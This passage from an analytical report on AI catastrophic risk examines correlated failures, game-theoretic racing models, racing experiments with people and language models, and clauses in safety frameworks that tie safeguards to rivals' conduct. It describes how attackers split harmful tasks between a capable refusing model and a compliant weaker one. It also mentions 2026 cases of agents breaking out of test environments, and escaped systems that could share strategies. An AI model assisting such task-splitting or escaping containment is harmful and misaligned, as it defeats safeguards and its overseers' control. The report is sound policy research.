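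Simultaneous accidents can also require the same emergency resources. In a companion paper with the same title, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) work through a large earthquake that damages both reactors and the pools that hold their spent fuel. Crews would have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start a cooling spray at the reactors, and both jobs need the same portable pumps, water supplies and operators. Similarly, a government team that could contain one company's runaway AI system might be unable to contain three at once. An assessor who relies on outside help when estimating a developer's risk at 0.2% could therefore underestimate the risk in years when several developers need that help at the same time.

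The NRC study describes the plant as it was in 2012, and its joint figures cover only periods when the reactors are running. The team had little data for the coupling factors and deliberately chose high values, so it probably overestimated the overlap. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues also warn that the analysis gets complicated very quickly with more than two reactors. Five AI developers can form 26 groups of two or more.

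### The failure data that AI lacks

Even with these gaps, nuclear analysts have far more data than an AI authority would. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause failures of equipment at American plants between 1989 and 2021. In 74 of them, every component in the group failed. Only 10 affected similar equipment at more than one reactor on a site, so the NRC concluded that links between reactors are usually weaker than links between redundant parts of one reactor. For now, it recommends multiplying the alphas for joint failures by 0.1 when the components belong to different reactors.

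In Chen's tests, AI models' exam errors were almost as correlated between companies as within them. This is a reason not to apply the nuclear discount to AI developers, because doing so would assume that safeguards are much more weakly linked between companies than within one.

Nuclear data is also getting scarcer. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in the five years from 1997 to 2001, and only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it makes the alphas harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues suggest that analysts may need a new method.

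Complete meltdowns are rarer still. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts between three and five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. The count depends on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima are treated as one event or three, so even counting past accidents requires deciding how to handle dependence. The paper also concludes that safety studies underestimate the frequency of nuclear accidents costing over $1 billion by about a factor of 100. If that's right, the single-reactor figures were too low, and accounting perfectly for the overlap wouldn't have corrected them. The assessed risks of individual AI developers could be too low in the same way.

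There has been no AI catastrophe to count, and there is no comparable record of smaller AI failures sorted by cause and by the number of developers affected. Companies also replace their models within months, while a pump design can stay in service for decades. An authority could start by collecting near misses, such as the 2026 cases in which agents broke out of test environments, and recording whether other developers' systems had the same weakness. AI is easier to study than nuclear power in one respect, because researchers can run copies of five companies' models through the same dangerous scenario thousands of times, which they can't do with reactors.

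### Harms that need several developers' models

The calculations so far leave out harms that an attacker can cause only by combining several developers' models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied this with pairs of models. Many harmful tasks have difficult parts that look harmless and easy parts that are plainly malicious. A leading model may do the difficult parts well but refuse the malicious ones, while a weaker model may comply with every request but lack the skill for the difficult parts. Someone with access to both can use the leading model for the difficult parts and the weaker model for the malicious ones, so the leading model never produces anything harmful.

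In one of their tests, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded much more than 3% of the time alone. The gain was smaller for one of the weaker models, which already succeeded about 25% of the time alone and reached only 31% with its best partner. The tasks were synthetic, another AI model did the grading, and all the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. But success generally rose with the ability of both models in the pair, which suggests that the problem won't disappear as models improve.

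An authority has to add this risk to the sum as a separate term:

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅ + c,

where c is the probability of a catastrophe that needs models from more than one developer. If the five shares already add up to 1% and c is 0.2%, the total could be 1.2% even though all five assessors did their work perfectly. The weaker model might also come from a company outside the scheme, or be an old open-weight model that nobody can recall.

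Estimating c is hard because there are so many combinations. A sixth developer would add 31 groups to the existing 26, and each company offers several models. Testing them all is impractical, but assessors could begin with the pairs that look most dangerous. In the same test, Jones and colleagues found that the most capable leading model was the best one to pair with four of the five weaker models. So assessors could test a new leading model in combination with the best available models with weak safeguards, and a new model with weak safeguards in combination with the leading ones.

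Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep running such tests for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could make an older model more dangerous. A stand-alone estimate could therefore go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

### How insurers limit correlated losses

Insurers have to take correlation seriously because it affects how much they may have to pay out at once. Suppose one insurer covers all five developers, and each catastrophe leads to a $10 billion claim. The expected cost is $100 million a year whether or not the failures are correlated. If they're independent, a $10 billion reserve is enough in all but one year in 25,000. With β at 0.5, there's a one in 1,000 chance each year that all five developers claim at once, and the insurer would need $50 billion to pay them.

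Insurers can respond by charging more, by capping what each policy pays or by refusing to cover the risk. Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require cover for catastrophic AI risks in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. This insurer could monitor the developers' safety practices and make cover conditional on meeting its standards.

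Such an insurer couldn't spread the risk very widely, because a shared flaw could produce claims from all its members in the same year. But it would see inside every major developer, so it would be better placed than any single company's assessor to notice a shared flaw. It would also have a financial reason to look for one, at least for losses up to the most it could be made to pay. Victims or the government would bear any losses beyond that.

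## Modelling how racing makes one developer's risk depend on another's

The calculations so far have treated each developer's true probability of causing a catastrophe as a fixed number, even where assessors might get it wrong. But developers are partly responding to their rivals when they decide how much to test a model, when to release it and how fast to build the next one.

### Risk as a function of everyone's choices

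Let a₁ stand for everything the first developer chooses that affects risk, such as its testing, security and release dates, and let a₂ and a₃ stand for the same choices at two rivals. The first developer's risk is then

p₁ = f₁(a₁, a₂, a₃).

Rivals can affect p₁ directly, for example if one of them publishes a way to bypass safeguards that also works on the first developer's model. They can also affect it indirectly by changing what the first developer chooses to do (a₁), which is mostly how racing affects p₁.

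To make a stand-alone estimate, the assessor assumes values for a₂ and a₃, usually the rivals' current conduct, and sets a₁ to what the developer plans to do if that conduct continues. The assessor then reports one value of the function, which is correct as long as the assumptions hold.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each have a risk of 0.3% a year, and the total risk limit is 0.9%. A then releases a model early, which raises its own risk to 0.5%. B and C cut their testing so as not to lose customers, and their risks rise to 0.6% each. (These numbers are invented.)

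| Risk per year | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When assessed | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| After A's early release | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| After B and C respond | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

All three estimates were right when the assessors made them, but the total has nearly doubled. Three quarters of the increase comes from B and C, which had planned no change. If the authority noticed the early release and reassessed only A, it would put the total at 1.1%.

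A could then respond by cutting its own testing further. To find where such responses would settle, game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Researchers have built several models of this kind for AI.

### Trading safety for speed

Most later models of AI races refer back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a developer down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

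A developer's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and one developer considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ.
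2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n.
3. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with enmity and the number of developers. It falls as μ grows, because capability then matters more for winning and a developer gains less by skimping on safety.

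With e = 1 and μ = 2, two developers take full precautions and the risk is zero. With five, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so the developers' separate probabilities add up exactly to the total. Each of the five wins a fifth of the time, so each has a 12% chance of causing a disaster. But an authority that assessed two developers before the other three entered would have correctly found no risk from either.

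Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when developers know more. Their formulas give these risks for the same values of e and μ:

| What each developer knows | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A developer that knows its own capability is low makes up for it by cutting precautions. When every developer's capability is public, the leader bases its precautions on the size of its lead over the runner-up, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

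These results have exceptions. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two developers and e = μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each developer knows only its own. More developers can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% for two developers and 1.3% for five, because only weak developers take risks and the winner among five is rarely weak.

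*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) challenges the earlier model's assumptions that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's system can do harm. In the paper's model, luck affects who wins a race between two developers. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise it is often safer, because developers that discover they are far apart compete less.

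They also find that the race is generally more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. Losers tend to be less capable and to cut more corners, and each developer is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. This version is closer to the present industry, in which several developers have powerful models in use at once.

### Whether more competitors make things worse

Models differ on whether licensing fewer developers is safer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a catastrophe happens if any developer loosens its restrictions past an unknown point that is the same for all of them. The total risk is therefore that of the most reckless developer, and adding the developers' figures would count the same danger several times.

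A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restrictions, and the developer that most wants to win determines which levels can be sustained.

A single developer would be more careful than two competitors. But beyond two, adding competitors makes developers less reckless, at least if they value winning less than avoiding a catastrophe. With N developers, the gain from being slightly more reckless than the rest is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.16 for five, while a catastrophe would destroy each developer regardless of how many there are.

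*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model where developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts more of the pool towards speed, which raises the risk. So to judge a merger or a new entrant, an authority needs to know the number of developers, whether a newcomer brings a separate source of danger, and how much a small lead is worth.

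### Gan's model of a shared hazard and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three developers. The model starts from the AI Futures Project's 18-month path from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, with its 75% chance of catastrophe. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

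The model works with a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. For a developer's frontier it has the form

hazard rate = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having models at the current capability level, k is the danger of moving to a new level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower research gives S more time to grow before each new level, but it also means spending more months at each level. In Gan's baseline, the extra safety knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the total danger.

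Adding up the hazard rate over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Each of the three developers contributes a third of the H that corresponds to its chosen research share, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three.

If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a business of some value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. The prize is a share π of everything the industry stands to gain, and π is one half in Gan's baseline. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival to the prize by e^κ. The baseline value of κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

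Suppose a developer is deciding whether to speed up enough to finish a month earlier. Let V, the "value of a month", be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if all N developers took a month longer.

1. Finishing a month earlier adds V/N to the shared hazard, because the developer is responsible for only one Nth of it.
2. The developer receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. Its better odds of winning the prize are worth another κ(N − 1)π/N.
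3. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the *hurdle*, which a month of delay has to clear before a racing developer will accept it. With three developers and r at 0.25%, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. (A hurdle of 1% means that a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.01.)

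If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, none gains a head start and the calculation includes the whole hazard. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25% a month. A racing developer therefore turns down delays that offer up to 33 times as much safety as a delay would need to offer under the common rule.

### What the calibrated model shows

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
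|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

In the last two rows, Gan assumes that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new developer instead adds its own full hazard, research shares can fall as developers join, but total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

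Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

Rivals might not slow down. Gan finds that, for small changes, they slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each developer keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. With three developers, the threshold is a prize worth three times that business, which is exactly the baseline value. By contrast, competitors in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* should slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school that employs two of the paper's economists.

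Racing also cancels some of the benefit of safety work. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racers in Gan's model would put the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but the developers would speed up and raise it to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. An assessor who measured a new safeguard at the developer's current speed would therefore overestimate how much it reduces risk.

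These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk, since the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose κ to make that an equilibrium. No value of κ does so if the period is shorter than about 13 months. The common rule produces an almost complete halt partly because developers in the model lose only 0.25% a month from delay, and the model leaves out revenue from customers and benefits to the public.

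Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The contest for the prize also explains less of the gap, though how much less depends on the order of the calculation. The direction of the result doesn't change, but its size depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is unknown.

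### Why fixed shares fail even though the hazards add

The hazards in Gan's model add exactly across developers. In the baseline race, each developer contributes about 0.46 to the cumulative hazard, equivalent to a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of the three causes a catastrophe is 0.63³, or 25%, which matches the total risk of 75%. An authority that knew the three hazards could add them to get the total hazard.

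Three fixed risk figures would still be unreliable, because each developer's risk depends on what the others do. Assessors who examined the developers while all three followed the common rule would correctly find a risk of about 2% at each and a total of about 6%. If the rule then lapsed, each developer would gain by speeding up, and each one's risk would climb from 2% to 37%. If one developer then slowed enough to cut its own risk to 0.06% while the others kept racing, the risk at each of the others would fall from 37% to about 34%, although neither had added a safeguard.

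The timing of an assessment matters too. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard arises in the second half of the increase in capability, which takes only the last three of the 18 months. A developer could therefore stay well within its share for more than a year before most of the danger arrived.

An authority can keep each developer within its share by enforcing the share continuously, which limits the developer's speed much as a common rule would. The share fails if the authority checks it only once and assumes that the developer will behave the same way whatever its rivals do.

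### When high risk stops a race

Whether developers stop racing when the danger becomes great depends on whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose a developer's rival will race whatever the developer does, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20% whether one or both of them race. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100. If the developer races, it has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −16. If it holds back, its expected payoff is −20. It therefore races, even though its expected payoff is negative. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −196 and −200, and racing would still be better by 4.

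If a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%, the payoff from racing falls to 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 100, or about −21, so the developer prefers to hold back. A more severe catastrophe then makes holding back more attractive.

Two of the models resemble the first version of this example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

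In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the loss from a catastrophe appears in the payoffs of both the developer that deploys first and the one that follows, so it cancels out when a developer decides whether to wait. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The result depends on treating the rival's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts it with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

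In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), high risk can also stop a race that is already under way. Two developers each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced developer is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. *Pacing* means that developers who have reached the threshold advance no faster than it does.

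In the simplest version, the hazard rate is constant above the threshold. For two developers that start level at the threshold, the outcome depends on how high that rate is:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.** If both race instead of pacing, each developer's profit grows faster by this amount, which more than makes up for the danger.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace.** Each would rather pace if the other does. But a developer facing a rival that races regardless would give up (1 − g)α in profit growth by slowing down, which is more than the hazard it would avoid.
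- **Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.** The danger is now great enough for a leader to slow down even if its rival keeps racing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Slowing down works in this model because the leader alone determines the danger. A leader at the threshold can avoid the hazard by slowing to the threshold's speed, at least until its rival catches up. A leader already above the threshold stays exposed until safety catches up, even if it pauses. Even when the risk is high, a leader far enough above the threshold keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

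Developers in this model can pace without a regulator because each can watch its rival and respond. In Gan's model, each developer picks one research share for the whole period, so it can't respond if a rival speeds up later, and a voluntary pledge doesn't hold. How well pacing works in practice therefore depends partly on how quickly developers can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is in the middle range and companies keep new models secret before releasing them, pacing can survive only if the delay before release is short enough. With a long delay, a developer can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At high enough hazard rates, pacing can survive any delay.

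*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, adds the role of trust. In its model, a developer that stops can't start again, and the danger ends when both have stopped. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If each finds out only after a delay, each prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and they may never stop. The same happens if each thinks the other is too likely to be a "crazy type" that will never stop, and a disaster is then certain.

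These findings seem to conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The models differ in what developers can do with the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each developer chooses its safety level once, so it can only adjust to how close the race is. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a developer can reward a rival's restraint with restraint of its own.

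### Interactions that lower the risk

One developer's conduct can also make another safer. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A publishes a safety technique that cuts the risk at each company by a third. Each developer's risk falls from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the total falls from 0.9% to 0.6%. The old estimates would then be too high, so their sum would still be a valid ceiling on the total.

In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. But the model also predicts that developers would respond to better safety research by speeding up. The result is more hopeful in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a developer gives up less profit by keeping to the safety threshold if the threshold rises faster. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above lowers the boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so the developers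 could agree to pace at a much lower level of danger. Racing can remain an equilibrium, though, and if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, it can do so even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing developer.

A rival's accident can serve as a warning. If a safety method fails at A without causing a catastrophe, B and C can check whether they have the same flaw and fix it. The accident might also persuade everyone that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. With boundaries of 0.5 and 1, developers that believed the hazard rate was 0.4 would race. If the accident raised their estimate to 0.7, they could either pace or go on racing. At 1.2, even a leader with a racing rival would have a reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers know the hazard, so this compares separate versions of their model. Tan expects such warnings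 to fail, because an accident short of extinction leaves the winner's prize intact. The disagreement is again about whether a developer can reduce the danger by holding back. Even on Tan's view, a warning could help engineers fix the flaw that caused the accident.

Gan's most surprising result is for the case where every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, so that they all work from one shared frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's odds of winning the prize. Each developer's research also moves the whole industry's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion, one Nth each. Each developer therefore weighs the full hazard against its own impatience, as it would under a common rule, and the hurdle falls to r. In the baseline, average research falls to the same 0.06%.

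This would require more openness than any developer now practises. If companies delay publishing their findings or keep some private, each has a head start from its unpublished research, and the race partly returns. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the published findings without publishing their own. The model includes only the danger from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, not the danger from terrorists and other attackers who could also read the findings.

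## Testing whether developers lower safeguards when rivals do

Models of racing assume that developers adjust to their rivals, but they can't show whether real people or companies do. Researchers have started to test this by having people, and then AI models, play a simplified race. Companies' safety frameworks are more direct evidence, because several describe when a rival's conduct would justify weaker safeguards.

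### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

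The winner could then lose everything in a "setback", which losers did not face. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time.

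The rules of the prize may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the 90% maximum, each player expects 59 points if both always choose Safe and fewer than 7 if both always choose Unsafe. But against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and expects 99 points. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest lead decides the race, so each player is always tempted to take a little more risk than the rival.

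Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. Suppose a player who has just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe next half the time if the rival had also chosen Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, the estimated chance rises to about 65%. The statistical model the researchers had registered in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It gives a smaller rise, to about 57%, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

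The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that people take risks when they fall behind, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind was associated with an increase in the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again, which is the opposite pattern. The experiment therefore provides better support for the claim that people match a rival's risk-taking, though the researchers warn against interpreting either finding as cause and effect.

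### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

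The best predictor of a player's next choice also differed. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum setback risk. People's play was much more varied than any single model's. The researchers sorted all the sequences into 11 common patterns, and people's play included every one, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

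The wording of the instructions could matter more than the incentives. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the instructions, varying it on a six-point scale from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It also isn't clear that models understand the game. In a separate check, a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

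### How far the games resemble company decisions

An authority cannot use either experiment to estimate how much a real company would relax its safeguards. The players were individuals deciding within two minutes for a couple of pounds, whereas a company has a board, lawyers, engineers who may object and a reputation to protect. The game also labels one option "Unsafe", and each player sees exactly what the rival did and how much risk it has built up, which real developers have to guess.

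The biggest difference is that a setback in the game hurts only the winner, while an AI catastrophe would also harm the public. That could make a company more careful than the players, or less careful if it ignores harm it won't bear itself. Companies also argue in their safety frameworks that a rival's recklessness makes their own caution pointless. The game can't test this argument, because each player's risk depends only on that player's choices.

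### Which frameworks refer to rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Company | What its framework provided for in October 2025 |
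|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
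| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote down conditions for relaxing safeguards, and Google DeepMind did so for security safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included the comparison with other developers in their tests of whether a model is dangerous, which can matter just as much. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If they read Meta's definition literally, each could conclude that its own model isn't critical because the same scenario could happen with the other company's model.

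The table shows the position in October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so the other companies' clauses may have changed since then.

Other industries also compare risks with a baseline, but usually a stricter one. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to secure it against theft. It's less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

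### What a company would have to establish

Anthropic justified its clause by saying that once another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic's own models would be "small". OpenAI said that such a developer would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk. To relax those safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that another developer had done this, find that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

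Williams and colleagues divide what a company would have to show into three steps:

1. **The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.** Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's announcements may exaggerate what its model can do, or report results from tests that aren't comparable.
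2. **The rival's safeguards are weaker.** Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider can't see all of them by using the model. Two companies may also get the same protection from different methods.
3. **Relaxing wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.** The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and then which safeguards it could reduce and by how much.

Mistakes in the first two steps matter mainly when a developer underestimates its rivals' safeguards, because it may then lower its own for no good reason. If it overestimates them, it simply keeps its own. Suppose each of five developers assesses the other four, and each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that an equally capable rival has weaker safeguards. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 assessments gives a developer a false reason to lower its safeguards.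 If it does lower them, the other four then have a rival whose safeguards really are weaker.

Companies also have an interest in finding such a rival, since safeguards cost money and delay releases. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for these clauses. Companies have commercial reasons to be strict too. Customers may prefer a company they trust, and a company that recognised a danger and then weakened its protection would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

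### When a rival's model makes strictness pointless

The case for these clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose developer B has released an open-weight model that can help terrorists build a biological weapon, and A has an equally capable model behind strong safeguards. The terrorists all know about B's model and can run it, and the chance that they cause a catastrophe is 0.5% a year. If A relaxes its safeguards, some of them switch to A's model, but there are no more terrorists than before and they are no more likely to succeed, so the total risk is still 0.5% a year.

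A's safeguards block some legitimate biologists and take up staff and computing power that A could use against dangers it can actually reduce. A strict company may also lose customers to the lax one, and with them its influence over how the industry develops. Biosecurity offers a partial precedent. According to Williams and colleagues, people in that field sometimes think one more laboratory working on a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do, though those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

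But the argument depends on every terrorist knowing about B's model and being able to use it. If one in five knows only A's more famous product, the total is about 0.4% while A is strict and rises to 0.5% when A relaxes. Open-weight models can also be harder to set up than a website is to use. And an attacker who has both models may be able to do more than with either one alone, as Jones and colleagues found with their pairs of models. To rely on the argument, a company would need evidence on all three points.

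When accidents grow with the number of users, a developer's safeguards keep most of their value even if a rival's are weak. Suppose developer B has 100 million users and its chatbot's advice seriously harms one in a million of them each year, or 100 people. Developer A has 400 million users and its chatbot harms one in 10 million, or 40 people. If A adopts B's standards, its chatbot harms 400 people, and the total rises from 140 to 500. A's stronger safeguards protected only its own users, so B's weak ones didn't reduce that protection. Williams and colleagues' examples of such accidents include bad health advice and help with suicide. These aren't catastrophes of the kind a total risk limit covers, but accidents with AI agents that control important equipment could grow with use in the same way.

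The argument for relaxing safeguards because a rival has done so is usually weakest for loss of control. A second system with the same weakness could double the risk, and Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to contain. The second system would add no risk only if it always failed together with the first, as equally reckless developers do in Polborn's model, or if the first had already done all the damage possible.

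### How small increases add up

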